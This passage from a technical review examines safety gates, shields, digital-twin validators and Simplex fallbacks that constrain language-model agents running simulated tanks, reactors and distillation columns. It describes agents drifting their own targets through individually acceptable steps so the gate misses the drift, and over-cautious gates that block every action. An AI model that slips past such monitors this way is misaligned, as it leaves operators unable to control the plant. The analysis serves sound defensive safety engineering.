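so the agent may use full flow up to 3.5 metres, a flow of 1 at 3.75 metres, 0.4 at 3.9 metres and nothing at 4.0.

A safety filter built this way replaces an unsafe request with the closest flow that satisfies the condition, which it finds by minimizing ½(q − q_agent)². For one valve, that flow is the smaller of the request and the limit. At 3.75 metres the limit is 1.0, so a request for 1.5 becomes 1.0 and a request for 0.8 passes unchanged. With several valves, the filter solves a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem, at each step.

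The slow valve breaks this simple version. At full flow, the condition requires the inflow to fall by 0.8 cubic metres a minute each minute, and the valve manages only 0.67, even before counting the reaction time. Ames and colleagues have a construction for such cases. The engineer picks a fixed evasive manoeuvre, which for a vehicle might be hard braking, and defines b as the smallest margin the plant would reach if the manoeuvre began now. For the tank, the manoeuvre is closing the valve, and the smallest margin is the room left when the flow has stopped:

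b = 4 − h − (q + 0.75q²)/10

This is the recoverable limit again. An exact formula gives the limit for the tank, but a larger plant may need a computer to predict the manoeuvre from every state. Ames and colleagues warn that this calculation becomes hard as the number of variables grows.

Under these conditions, any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the inequality provably keeps the plant in the safe set. The proof assumes that the equations describe the plant correctly, that the controller has the plant's true state, and that the equipment can carry out the command the inequality requires.

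Ames and colleagues acknowledge that noise and modelling errors can push a plant out of the set, but note that the method then drives it back. That helps a robot that has strayed a few centimetres, but not this tank, because no inflow setting lowers the level while the outlet is blocked, and spilled water stays on the floor. When harm is irreversible, the margin has to be large enough to prevent the first crossing.

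Most of their applications are in robots and cars. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies the method to a much larger machine, the VISTA F-16 jet.

### Shielding

Some limits concern the order and timing of actions. For instance, a valve may wear out if a controller keeps switching it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) handles such rules with a *shield*, a monitor that a program builds from a formal rule and a coarse model of the plant.

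Their example is also a tank, which holds 100 litres of hot water. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. They write these rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, in which G means "always" and X means "at the next step", one second later. Two of the rules are:

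G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The second requires a valve that closes to stay closed for two more steps. The program then builds the shield in four steps:

1. It turns the rules into an automaton, a diagram of states in which any violation leads to an error state, and describes the possible behaviour of the tank in the same form.
2. It combines the two into a game. The environment chooses any change in level that the model allows, and the controller chooses whether to open or close the valve. For this tank, the game has 602 states.
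3. It finds every state from which the controller can avoid the error state whatever the environment does.
4. During operation, it permits only actions that keep the game among those states.

The third step computes a recoverable set, this time for a plant described in discrete steps. The resulting shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This limit comes from the computation, so nobody had to work it out or write it down. Under the wear rule, the valve must stay open for three seconds once opened, which can add 6 litres, so opening it at 93 litres can bring the tank to 99.

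A shield can be placed before the agent, where it offers a list of safe actions, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe ones. In the second arrangement, the agent can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. The shield has to stay in place after training because an agent whose unsafe actions are always replaced may never learn to avoid them. Even if the agent is penalized for each unsafe choice, Alshiekh and colleagues give no guarantee that the final policy is free of them.

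The shield provably enforces the rules and forbids no more than it has to, but only while the real tank behaves as the model allows. If the inflow reached 2.5 litres a second, three seconds would add 7.5 litres, and a valve opened at 93 litres would flood the tank. Any departure from the model counts in the mathematics as a win for the controller, so the proof gives no protection from then on.

Bensalem and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle, because a shield requires known dynamics and those of a language-model agent's surroundings are rarely known. The objection is strong for an agent that browses the web or moves around a care home. It is weaker for a tank, where an engineer can measure the maximum inflow and add a margin. A chemical plant falls somewhere in between, because it has many coupled units and its materials age.

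### Where written limits go wrong

The limits so far protect only against overflow and running dry. If a second line carried a liquid that reacts violently with the contents, an agent could cause a fire at a level of 1 metre without breaking any of them. Testing proposals against a simulated plant has the same weakness. Vyas and colleagues state that their simulation can check an action only against faults that somebody has modelled.

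Permitting only listed actions helps block actions that nobody foresaw. In one of Vyas and colleagues' scenarios, a simulated mixing plant had a degraded main pump. The smaller of their two models, GPT-4o-mini, switched on every device the recovery required but also kept switching on the main pump. Of its 184 activations, 71 were unwanted. A rule that checked only for the required devices would have accepted all 71, while a list of permitted devices would have blocked them. Such a list does not help when a permitted action has an unforeseen consequence.

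A limit that is right when an engineer writes it can also become wrong as the equipment ages. If wear makes the tank's valve take five minutes to close instead of three, 7 cubic metres enter after a stop command at full flow. A gate that still acts at 3.5 metres then lets the tank overflow, even though its code is correct and nobody has tampered with it. Vyas and colleagues simulated a comparable change in a chemical reactor, where deposits gradually reduced heat transfer. The cooling valve opened towards its maximum, but the temperature kept rising past its safety threshold. The fouled reactor could not recover at a feed rate that a clean one could have handled, and only a lower rate made it controllable again.

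Disturbances larger than the assumed ones have a similar effect, and a bigger margin does not always fix it. Suppose rain enters the tank at 0.25 cubic metres a minute. During a four-minute stop, it raises the level by 0.1 metres, which the limit could allow for, but the rain continues after the valve has closed. With the outlet blocked, every starting level eventually leads to an overflow. The recoverable set is therefore empty, and the tank needs an overflow pipe because no limit on the agent can help.

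Adding margins for every such possibility makes the limits too strict. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a maximally cautious layer could certifiably block every action. Operators may struggle to tell when this has happened, because the same string of refusals appears when permitted actions exist but the agent can't find one. Vyas and colleagues tested a reactor whose cooling valve was stuck nearly closed. GPT-4o-mini failed to find acceptable setpoints in six of ten runs, mostly because it used up its retries. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten, typically after about two retries, so acceptable setpoints did exist. A filter that calculates the nearest permitted command avoids this ambiguity, because its optimization problem lacks a solution only when no command is permitted.

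Limits that are sensible separately can conflict. Suppose the water reaches the invented tank through a heat exchanger, which overheats if the flow falls below 0.5 cubic metres a minute. When the water level is above 3.93 metres, the overflow limit requires a flow below 0.5, which the heat exchanger's limit forbids. Each limit has its own recoverable set and its own emergency action, which is closing the valve to prevent overflow and opening it to prevent overheating. A state can lie in both recoverable sets even though no single command keeps the plant in both.

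Designers can find such conflicts by analysing the limits together before the agent runs. Ames and colleagues describe how to search for one recoverable set that respects several limits at once. Alshiekh and colleagues call a set of rules *realizable* if some controller can satisfy all of them, and they solve a game to determine whether one exists. If the valve on their 100-litre tank had to keep each setting for a minute instead of three seconds, opening it could add 120 litres and overflow the tank, while never opening it could let the tank run dry, so no controller could satisfy the rules against both.

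When a goal conflicts with a safety limit, the goal can give way. The optimization that Ames and colleagues use lets the controller miss its target, at a penalty, but never relaxes the safety inequality. A conflict between two safety limits can't be resolved this way. People have to decide which limit to breach, such as whether to flood the floor or overheat the exchanger, and they should decide before the conflict arises.

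### Limits drafted by a language model

Plants have far more written rules than any engineer wants to translate by hand, and language models are good at reading them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, used one to turn a machine-safety standard, ISO 13849-1, into a rule for robots that work near people. They told the model to act as a senior functional safety expert and to extract the relevant quantities. The result was

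d ≥ v_max · T_stop + d_offset

where d is the distance between person and robot, v_max their greatest relative speed, T_stop the time from the camera image to the safety signal, and d_offset an allowance for braking. This has the same structure as the tank limit, with one term for the reaction and another for the stop. The procedure sets d_offset at 1.5 times the braking distance, a margin it applies after the model has answered.

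The model works only at the design stage. On the machine, two small computers evaluate the rule independently. The distance comes from a neural network that detects people in camera images, so the rule is only as reliable as that detection.

Huang and colleagues measured T_stop over 10,000 cycles. It averaged between 35 and 40 milliseconds in three scenes, and the longest was about 58. At a relative speed of 2 metres a second, the person and the robot would get about 12 centimetres closer in 58 milliseconds. They call this the worst case, but a rarer delay could be longer than any they observed. A sensor fault took about two seconds to detect, because they had set the threshold that high to avoid false alarms. At that speed, the person and the robot could get 4 metres closer before the fault was detected. The design relies on the second computer for monitoring in the meantime.

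The experiments tested speed, fault detection and recognition. They did not test whether, or how often, the model would draft a wrong rule. The paper leaves engineers to verify each rule. Bensalem and colleagues likewise list automatically translating informal policies into checkable rules as an open problem.

The danger is that a model writes a rule that is clear and executable but wrong. Given the sentence "the inflow must stop before the tank overflows", it might write "close the valve at 4.0 metres". This rule is easy to read and works the same way every time, but the tank overflows because neither the sentence nor the rule accounts for the time the valve takes to close. A reviewer who only compares the rule with the sentence may approve it. Testing the rule on cases with known answers is a better check. In this example, the rule should allow full flow at 3.4 metres and block it at 3.6,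 and it should allow a flow of 1 at 3.8 metres and block it at 3.85.

### Checking advice against a versioned plant description

Written limits can also be used to judge advice that a person will carry out. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that compares a language model's recommendation with a written description of a particular plant. The framework is for testing before deployment, not for checking recommendations in a running plant.

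ADMITBench is built on the premise that a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad action. A model may recognize that a reactor has lost cooling and still recommend a step that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect flow reading or comes too late. A model that cannot identify the fault may still give sound advice, such as telling the operator to hold the plant steady and verify a reading. The benchmark therefore scores diagnosis and action separately and accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as proper answers when the evidence or the model's authority is insufficient.

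The framework first converts the model's answer into an action record, which includes the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence, the checks already made and the way to undo the action. A fixed program then compares the record with a *plant profile*. The profile has a version number and four files: a manifest, a map of the plant's states and transitions, a map of its safety case (the reasons for considering operation safe), and a set of procedures and test cases. The record has to pass five tests:

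- T0: the record is complete and fits the profile.
- T1: the evidence is available, valid and consistent with the state of the plant.
- T2: the record addresses the hazard well enough to justify the action, or hands the decision to someone else.
- T3: the model's authority, the procedure and the preconditions allow the action.
- T4: the predicted physical consequences stay acceptable for a set period.

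If the record fails any of them, it gets no overall score. If it passes all five, its score is

A = 0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅

where s₁ to s₄ rate its quality on T1 to T4 and s₅ rates its usefulness compared with other permitted actions. An ordinary weighted average would let a persuasive diagnosis compensate for a forbidden action, and this rule prevents that. Misra and colleagues describe the weights as reporting choices for this release and recommend publishing the separate results as well.

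The profile or the program's configuration fixes the period for T4, so the model cannot exclude a delayed consequence by shortening the period. In the invented tank, if the stop begins at 3.6 metres and full flow, the level after two minutes is 3.97 metres. A two-minute prediction would pass, but the tank would overflow about 15 seconds later.

ADMITBench also defines three levels of authority. An advisory model may explain, recommend checks and escalate. A supervised model may propose limited corrections for a person to approve, and a constrained autonomous model may propose actions within a predefined vocabulary and operating range. Authority can shrink during an incident, for example when sensors become unreliable, but a request from the model cannot expand it. In one distillation-column case, the model must escalate and fails if it tries to adjust the column itself.

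The first release has two profiles, for a stirred reactor and a distillation column, both written by the same project. It reports no results for any model and has no hidden test cases, so it does not yet show how often good diagnoses lead to bad actions. It also has every problem that written limits have. The program always gives the same verdict for the same record, profile and settings, so a wrong constraint in a profile produces the same wrong verdict each time. Misra and colleagues want engineers to review every profile and to record the source and reason for each rule.

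Versioning makes such errors easier to deal with once somebody finds them. If an engineer discovers that the tank's valve needs five minutes to close, the team can correct the profile, rerun the old action records and see which approved actions would have flooded the tank.

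## Testing a proposal in simulation before it is carried out

A written limit can reject a setpoint that is out of range, but a setpoint within range can still be harmful because of what the plant does over the next half hour. A predictive gate can check for this using a digital twin, a simulation kept in step with the plant's measured state. The gate copies the current state into the twin, applies the agent's proposal, runs the simulation ahead of real time, and admits the proposal only if the simulated plant stays within its limits.

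Rosenthal tested such a gate in July 2026 on his simulated distillation column, which boils a mixture of two liquids to separate them, so that the lighter one leaves at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. The operator wants the lighter liquid to make up 99% of the molecules in the top product and 1% in the bottom product. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposes new targets for both percentages every five minutes.

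### How the gate looks ahead

The gate treats each proposal in the same way:

1. It copies the full state of the column, which consists of the composition and the amount of liquid at 41 places, or 82 numbers in all.
2. It gives the copy the proposed targets and simulates 30 minutes, with the conventional controller running and the feed held as it is now.
3. It compares the whole simulated course with nine constraints. These cover the purity of both products, the liquid held at the top and bottom of the column, physically possible compositions and flows, and the range of the actuators.
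4. If the course breaks no constraint, the gate passes the targets on. Otherwise it sends the last targets it accepted and logs the constraint, the margins on all nine, the rejected proposal and the substitute.

The margin on an upper limit is the limit minus the simulated value, so a negative margin means a violation. The gate blocks a proposal when any margin falls below −0.000001. Rosenthal added this tolerance during the evaluation because rounding in the simulator had made a column exactly on its target count as a violation. The gate also blocks a proposal if the simulation produces no answer. The gate contains no learned component, so anyone with the twin, the constraints and the tolerance can reproduce each verdict.

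If the gate rejects the first proposal in a run, there is no earlier accepted target to substitute, so the run ends.

### Four ways to run the same column

Rosenthal compared four arrangements on the same column:

- conventional feedback loops with fixed targets
- model predictive control with fixed targets
- the agent choosing targets for the model predictive controller, without a gate
- the same agent and controller with the gate

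The last two differ only in the gate. The gate evaluation covered four operating points and five scenarios, with ten random seeds for each combination because the model's answers vary from run to run, giving 200 runs with the gate. Another 50 runs without the gate, at the normal operating point, bring the total to 250. Each run simulated an hour and allowed up to 12 decisions. In one scenario nothing changed. In the other four, after five minutes, the feed's flow rose or fell by 20 percent or its composition rose or fell by 10 percent.

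The main measure is the integrated absolute error:

IAE = ∫ |actual − target| dt

The score adds up the distance from the target over time, so a purity that is off by 0.02 for 30 minutes scores 0.6. The distance is measured from the operator's target because an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by moving its own target to match the column's current state.

The gate helped most at an operating point with a high feed rate, when the flow rose by a further 20 percent. In six of ten earlier runs without the gate, the agent had abandoned the operator's target. With the gate, the median error fell from 6.40 to 0.49 and the 95th percentile from 11.46 to 0.77. With only ten runs, the 95th percentile is effectively the worst run. At a second high-feed point, the 95th percentile fell from 9.48 to 0.60.

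These improvements are large, but they are measured against an agent that performed badly. Model predictive control with fixed targets scored about 0.38 on comparable disturbances across a wider set of operating points, so the gated agent was probably still worse than no agent. In the remaining disturbance scenarios at the high-feed points, the gate made little difference to the error.

### When the target sits on the limit

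Over the whole evaluation, the gate checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590. Rosenthal sorts these blocks by effect. In 318 cases, the gate replaced an off-target proposal with the operator's target. In another 221, it blocked the operator's target and substituted the same target, which changed nothing. The other 51 blocks came at the first decision and ended the run.

The upper limit on the purity of the top product triggered 534 of the 590 blocks. That limit was 0.99, exactly the operator's target. After a disturbance, the conventional controller tended to settle between 0.000036 and 0.00063 above the target, which is excellent control but still exceeded the limit.

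Once the column is violating the limit, the content of a proposal hardly affects whether it passes. The simulation starts from the present state, so it shows a violation in its first moments, and even a target that would bring the purity back down can fail. At the normal operating point, the gate blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in every run of three scenarios, and the column held the operator's target for the hour. The ten runs of each scenario were identical to the last digit because the language model no longer influenced them.

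With the gate, the error in these three scenarios was the same or lower. When the feed flow fell, for instance, it was 0.061 instead of 0.198. The agent's proposals had been making things worse, and the gate removed them. But 534 and 318 add up to 262 more than 590, so the purity limit triggered at least 262 of the 318 useful corrections. That limit would have stopped good proposals too. Switching the agent off would have had the same effect in these runs, with fewer resources.

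At an operating point with a low feed rate, where the agent needed the least correction, the overlap caused the gate to stop all 50 runs at the first decision. Without the gate, the agent had shown no drift in ten runs there and a median error of about 0.08. In the gated runs, the agent proposed exactly the operator's target, the simulated purity rose 0.00048 above the limit after a tenth of a minute, and there was no earlier target to fall back on. The runs therefore ended before the disturbance due at five minutes. The operating points where the agent behaved badly stayed in service.

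Rosenthal reports that before the evaluation he correctly predicted these 50 failures but wrongly predicted almost no blocks at the normal operating point.

The obvious remedy is to put the target inside the limit:

target ≤ limit − δ

where δ is larger than the controller's usual overshoot. A δ of 0.001 would cover every offset in the study, giving a target of 0.989 or, if the product must reach 0.99, a limit of 0.991. Rosenthal puts this first among his proposed changes but did not test it. It also seems worth asking what the limit was for. A product that is slightly too pure may waste energy, but it is hard to see how it endangers anyone. A gate that treats a quality limit like a safety limit will halt the plant for reasons that no operator would accept.

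### A drift made of acceptable steps

The agent's worst behaviour at the high-feed points began when it misread its instructions. They were to minimize the integrated absolute error, but they did not define the error. Minimizing it could mean holding the operator's target or keeping the target close to the column's actual state. In some runs, when the feed disturbed the column, the agent took the second reading and moved its target to follow the plant.

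The following example uses invented numbers to explain why the gate let this begin. The bottom target is 0.010 and the limit is 0.030. After the disturbance, the composition reaches 0.014, and the agent proposes 0.014 as the new target. The column drifts to 0.019, so the agent proposes 0.019, and then 0.025. The gate admits all three because a column held at any of these values for 30 minutes stays below 0.030. The danger comes from the sequence of proposals, which the simulation never includes because it holds one proposal constant for the full 30 minutes, a period in which the real agent makes six decisions.

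A longer simulation would not help, because a column held at 0.025 for ten hours would still be below 0.030. In the real evaluation, the gate blocked 47 proposals from drifting runs at the two high-feed points, and all of these violations appeared within the first five minutes of the 30-minute simulations.

The substitute causes the next failure. When the agent in the example proposes 0.032, the gate blocks it and sends the last accepted target, which is now 0.025. The column stays within its limits but holds two and a half times as much impurity as the operator wants. Rosenthal calls this containment without recovery. None of the runs that he checked, with or without the gate, came back to within 0.001 of the operator's target before the hour was over. (The choice of something better to fall back on is a design question of its own.)

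The gate can also stop the agent from correcting a long drift. In a first evaluation, the agent sometimes proposed going straight back to the operator's target, and the gate blocked the move. In the logged example, the simulation predicted a negative flow, which is physically impossible, so the gate kept the drifted target. Blocked returns made up 7 of 48 blocks at the two high-feed points, but none of 47 when Rosenthal repeated those runs with new seeds, so they seem to depend on the course of a particular run. A return in several smaller steps might have passed, but he did not try one.

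The problem could be fixed inside the boundary in two ways. The gate could simulate the agent's future decisions along with the plant, but its decision would then depend on the language model. A simpler fix is to limit how far any proposal may lie from the operator's target. In the invented example, a maximum distance of 0.005 would admit a proposal of 0.014 and refuse one of 0.019. Joo and Kim's cap on total change works similarly in their air-handling plant. But the agent was most useful when the column had to reach a distant new target, and with this limit someone would have to authorize a new reference point for each such move.

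Rosenthal found a simpler fix, which was to add one instruction to the agent's prompt that removed the ambiguity. When he ran the agent again without the gate, drift fell from six out of ten runs to none at the worst operating point, and from five to none at the second high-feed point. The median error at the worst point was 0.126, compared with 0.49 for the gate with the old prompt.

One sentence in the prompt therefore helped the column more than the gate did. The gate is still needed to limit the damage from mistakes that nobody has found yet, since a better prompt only makes a known mistake rarer. Nobody had noticed the ambiguity until the agent acted on it, and the next one may not show up in testing. Rosenthal also tried the new wording with only one model.

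### Why the gate caught 100 percent

The study reports that the gate intercepted every unsafe proposal. To calculate the interception rate, Rosenthal labelled a proposal unsafe if any of its logged margins was below −0.000001, then compared the labels with the gate's decisions and found that all 1,839 labels matched.

This result was almost guaranteed, because the gate blocks a proposal when a margin is below −0.000001 and the label applies the same threshold to the same margins. The comparison could reveal a logging bug or a block that the software failed to apply, but not a dangerous proposal that the simulation wrongly called safe. The early steps of the drift also count as safe under this definition, although they led to the worst results in the study. Rosenthal says that the figure is true by construction and asks readers not to treat it as an empirical success.

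Measuring a meaningful rate requires a separate check, such as a more detailed simulator, measurements from a real column, or engineers who label the proposals without seeing the gate's results.

The study is also a preprint by a single author about one simulated column, and the gate results come from one language model. Behaviour differed a good deal between models. The second model, Nemotron-3-Super, trailed model predictive control at holding the column steady by a factor of about two, compared with ten for the first. Two others could not keep to the required output format and completed no runs. The mechanisms are more likely than the numbers to apply elsewhere. Any gate that tests one constant proposal at a time will miss a slow drift, and any target placed on a limit will cause blocks, whichever model makes the proposals.

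### Simulation against other validators

A twin is only one way to check a proposal. *OperAItor* compares five ways on a simulated plant in which a reactor feeds a distillation column. The researchers gave the plant 20 fault scenarios, such as failed pumps, leaks and lost cooling. Without an agent, 18 of them end in a plant stop. A language-model agent may change setpoints, reduce the feed or start a spare pump, and its proposals go through one of these validators:

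- *None*: the software checks only that the command exists and is in range.
- *Judge*: a second call to the same language model reviews the proposal.
- *Twin*: a 30-minute simulation compares the proposal with doing nothing.
- *Rules*: ADMITBench's tests T0 to T3 check the written record of the action.
- *Rules and twin*: the same tests, followed by a 30-minute simulation.

Unlike Rosenthal's gate, the twin here can accept a partial remedy for a plant already in trouble. It first looks for a proposal that restores normal operation. If it finds none, it takes the best proposal so far, provided that this improves on doing nothing, and schedules another decision ten minutes later. A gate with absolute limits would refuse every proposal in that situation.

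The combined validator mixes the two approaches. It expresses each margin as a fraction:

m = (limit − value) / (limit − normal value)

so m is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. The column's pressure is normally 1.0 bar, with a limit of 1.35. If doing nothing would let it rise to 1.14 bar, the margin is 0.6. The validator rejects a proposal that would bring the margin below 0.4, which means a pressure above 1.21 bar. It also rejects any proposal whose simulation crosses a limit, even if doing nothing would be worse.

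The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. GPT-5 nano appears twice because the researchers tested it in two setups, one where it made a decision every five minutes during a fault and one where it made decisions only at new events.

| Model | None | Judge | Twin | Rules | Rules and twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, new events only | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
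| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

No validator performs best in every case. Each cell comes from a single run per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance. The twin's clearest benefit, a drop from nine stops to five, came when the agent acted repeatedly and had more opportunities to do harm.

A simulation can catch a command that is within the allowed range but still harmful. In one scenario, the drum that collects liquid at the top of the column was leaking, and the agent without a validator lowered the drum's level setpoint. The command was in range, but it drained the drum faster, and the plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run instead of 46. With the twin, the agent's plan reduced the feed and the demand on the drum, and the drum lasted until the leak ended.

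Another scenario showed the same problem as the drifting targets. As a hydrogen vent slowly lost capacity, the agent repeatedly reduced the feed and changed the pressure. These changes upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and the plant stopped after the fault had cleared.

The largest improvement in the table, from 13 stops to seven for Llama 3.2 3B, probably had little to do with blocking. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, this small model did nothing without a validator, but with the rules it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. The rules require a structured record of the action and return specific feedback, and filling in that record may have led the model to a usable command. *OperAItor* does not separate this effect from that of the checks themselves.

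The judge gave mixed results and made things worse in two of the five rows. It is the same model as the agent, so it is likely to make the same mistakes.

A gate cannot fix every fault. In four scenarios the column's condenser lost most of its cooling, and an offline search found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. The best available response was to call for help. The search did not cover combinations of actions, which might still work.

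Vyas and colleagues used a simulation differently, to give the agent feedback. If the simulated plant fails to recover, the agent is told why and tries again, up to five times on their reactor. GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable action in 28 of 30 runs there, and GPT-4o-mini in 23. Runs that ended with the fallback in control count as failures, so these figures measure the agent's usefulness more than the plant's safety.

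The number of attempts the agent gets depends on how much computation each check requires. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* recommends allowing many retries when a check only consults a table of permitted states, and few when each check needs a simulation. It also recommends telling the agent which limit its proposal would breach, by how much and with which actuator, since a refusal alone gives the agent little information for revising the proposal.

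Time is a serious constraint. When GPT-5 nano made decisions at new events, each took an average of 8 seconds without a validator, 28 with the rules and 118 with the twin. Mistral 7B, on the researchers' own hardware, averaged 405 seconds (6.75 minutes) with the twin. *OperAItor* stops the plant's clock while the agent and the validator work, so the delay did not affect the results, but it would on a running plant. When the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column fails, the plant stops 6.9 minutes later if nobody acts. Almost any delay in noticing the fault would therefore make Mistral's average decision too late.

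### When the twin differs from the plant

All of these results come from twins far better than any a real plant could have. Rosenthal's gate copies the simulated column, including the composition at every stage, which no plant measures in full. The twin in *OperAItor* is also an exact clone, faults included. Vyas and colleagues assume that the twin is representative and say that if it differed from the plant, the validator would need to account for uncertainty. None of the three tested an inaccurate model.

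The twin has to predict purity very precisely. In Rosenthal's study, the column exceeded its purity limit by at most 0.00063 after a disturbance. A twin that misjudged purity by 0.001 could have wrongly approved or wrongly rejected a proposal in any of those cases.

Some tests deliberately check actions in a different simulation from the one that selected them, though the closest example is very small. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (2026) describes a learned twin that selects actions for a sewage works. The researchers checked those actions on BSM2, a separate simulation based on the physics and biology of treatment. One selection rule preferred actions that resembled the twin's training data. All three of its choices were unsafe on BSM2, because the actions most similar to that data were aggressive cuts in dissolved oxygen. Two stricter rules made no unsafe choices in the same three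 cases, but a sample that small is statistically compatible with a true unsafe rate of about 70 percent. With the prediction horizon set to 16, both stricter rules still had an unsafe rate of one third.

The evidence from moving machines is somewhat more encouraging. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tests a safety filter at 4 metres a second on 16 obstacle layouts. The researchers lowered the friction without updating any of the models. At 85 percent of the assumed friction, the planner alone was unsafe on three layouts and the filtered system on none. At 70 percent, the planner alone was unsafe on seven and the filtered system on one. The filter therefore tolerated a fairly large error in one known quantity, but a chemical plant can differ from its digital twin in many quantities at once, including some that nobody has thought to vary.

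A designer can also simulate each proposal with several plausible versions of the plant. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) does something similar for robots with uncertain physical parameters. The researchers ran only one detailed check for each range of parameters, and they warn that the result is then reliable only if the assumed values are close to the true ones. Running more simulations reduces that dependence but takes more time than the pump failure above allows.

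Operators can also check the twin during use. The tutorial recommends comparing predicted and actual behaviour during a slow change. If the twin predicts that a vessel will reach 80 °C in ten minutes and it reaches 86 °C, the gate's next decision deserves less trust, and the plant can return to conventional control. This check detects an error only after the gate has approved a change based on the faulty prediction, so it suits slow changes that an operator can still reverse.

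The remaining option is a wider margin. If past comparisons show that the twin can be wrong by e, the gate should admit a proposal only when every predicted margin is at least e. This brings back the trouble with targets on limits, because the target now has to satisfy

target ≤ limit − δ − e

If the purity limit is Rosenthal's 0.99, δ is his largest overshoot of 0.00063, and the error is 0.001, the highest workable target is about 0.988. An operator who has promised customers 0.99 has to justify a higher limit or pay for a better digital twin.

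## What controls the plant after a refusal

Refusing a command does not determine what the plant does instead. Feed keeps flowing and reactions keep releasing heat while the agent works out another proposal. The boundary therefore also needs a fallback controller, fixed rule or person to run the plant whenever the agent's commands are not in effect.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known arrangement began as a response to factories keeping outdated control software because nobody dared to change it, a problem described in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995). In one of the paper's anecdotes, a line manager refused to install an improved process that a research department had proved on a pilot plant. The technician who wrote the PLC programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had halted the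 process.

The usual protection at the time was to run the same software on several computers and take a majority vote. This does not protect against design errors, because every copy contains them. It also complicates upgrades. If engineers upgrade one computer of three, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, those two outvote the third even when a new bug makes them wrong.

Simplex instead combines controllers that behave differently but both meet the safety requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurized cabin both keep passengers alive. It has three parts:

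- a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has fully verified
- a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified
- switching logic that decides which of them controls the plant

The switching logic lets the complex controller act only while the plant will remain in a recoverable state. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines a state as recoverable if the simple controller can still rescue the plant from it. An AI agent can take the complex controller's place because the scheme doesn't depend on how that controller makes decisions.

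In one common construction, the recoverable set is an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, where x lists how far the plant is from its target and the matrix P comes from an analysis of the simple controller. With invented numbers, the test for a heated vessel might be

(T/20)² + (R/6)² < 1

where T is the excess temperature in °C and R is its rise in °C a minute. A vessel 16 °C too hot but steady scores 0.64 and passes. If it is also heating at 4 °C a minute, it scores 1.08, and the simple controller should already have taken over.

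Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea with an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked. According to the report, the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues then applied the idea to a plasma deposition system for making semiconductors in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998).

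A faulty program can also keep the simple controller from running by using too much processor time. Sha and colleagues suggest giving the simple controller higher priority. They also route the complex controller's communication through the safety unit, which can then cut it off. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original design still protects only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers share a computer, an operating system crash stops both. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) puts the learned components and the safety functions in two strongly isolated domains on one chip. That should contain a software crash, but a power failure would still stop both.

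### A reactor with ten minutes to spare

How quickly the fallback must take over depends on the plant. Suppose a reactor normally runs at 120 °C and becomes dangerous at 160 °C. After a fault, it heats at 4 °C a minute, so it reaches the dangerous temperature in ten minutes. The designers allow at most half of that time for detecting the fault and handing over, a fraction assumed for this example rather than taken from a safety standard. That leaves five minutes for the cooling to take effect and for errors in the estimated heating rate.

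The agent makes a decision every five minutes, and a handover takes two. If the fault begins just after a decision, up to five minutes pass before the next one. Even if the agent recognizes the fault then, the fallback gets control after seven minutes, at 148 °C. That is two minutes over the limit and leaves three minutes for the cooling to work.

A separate monitor can do much better. The reactor gains 8 °C during a two-minute handover, so the handover has to begin by 132 °C for the fallback to have control at 140 °C. If the monitor checks the temperature every second, the temperature rises by less than 0.1 °C between checks, so a trip at 130 °C leaves a margin of about 2 °C.

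Lowering the trip temperature cannot make up for a monitor that runs only once per agent cycle. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule that shrinks the recoverable set by the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between checks. For the reactor, that is 4 × 5 = 20 °C, so the trip would have to be at 112 °C. This is below the normal operating temperature, so the fallback would never give up control of the plant.

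Sha and colleagues prove a related limit for a version of Simplex with three computers, in which two can vote to replace the one in charge. The replacement is complete within 2T of the fault becoming detectable, where T is the longest sampling period in the group. If one computer sampled every five minutes, the limit would rise to ten minutes, which is the reactor's entire margin.

The monitor and the fallback therefore have to run outside the agent's cycle. Speeding up the agent is not a dependable alternative, because a language model's response time varies and a validated decision took minutes on average in the *OperAItor* tests. A gate that checks only proposals does nothing if the agent crashes and stops sending them, but a monitor that watches the plant still works.

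The ten minutes may themselves be optimistic. If the heating rate doubled with every 10 °C, the reactor would go from 120 to 160 °C in about 3.4 minutes:

time = ∫₀⁴⁰ dT / (4 · 2^(T/10)) ≈ 3.4 minutes

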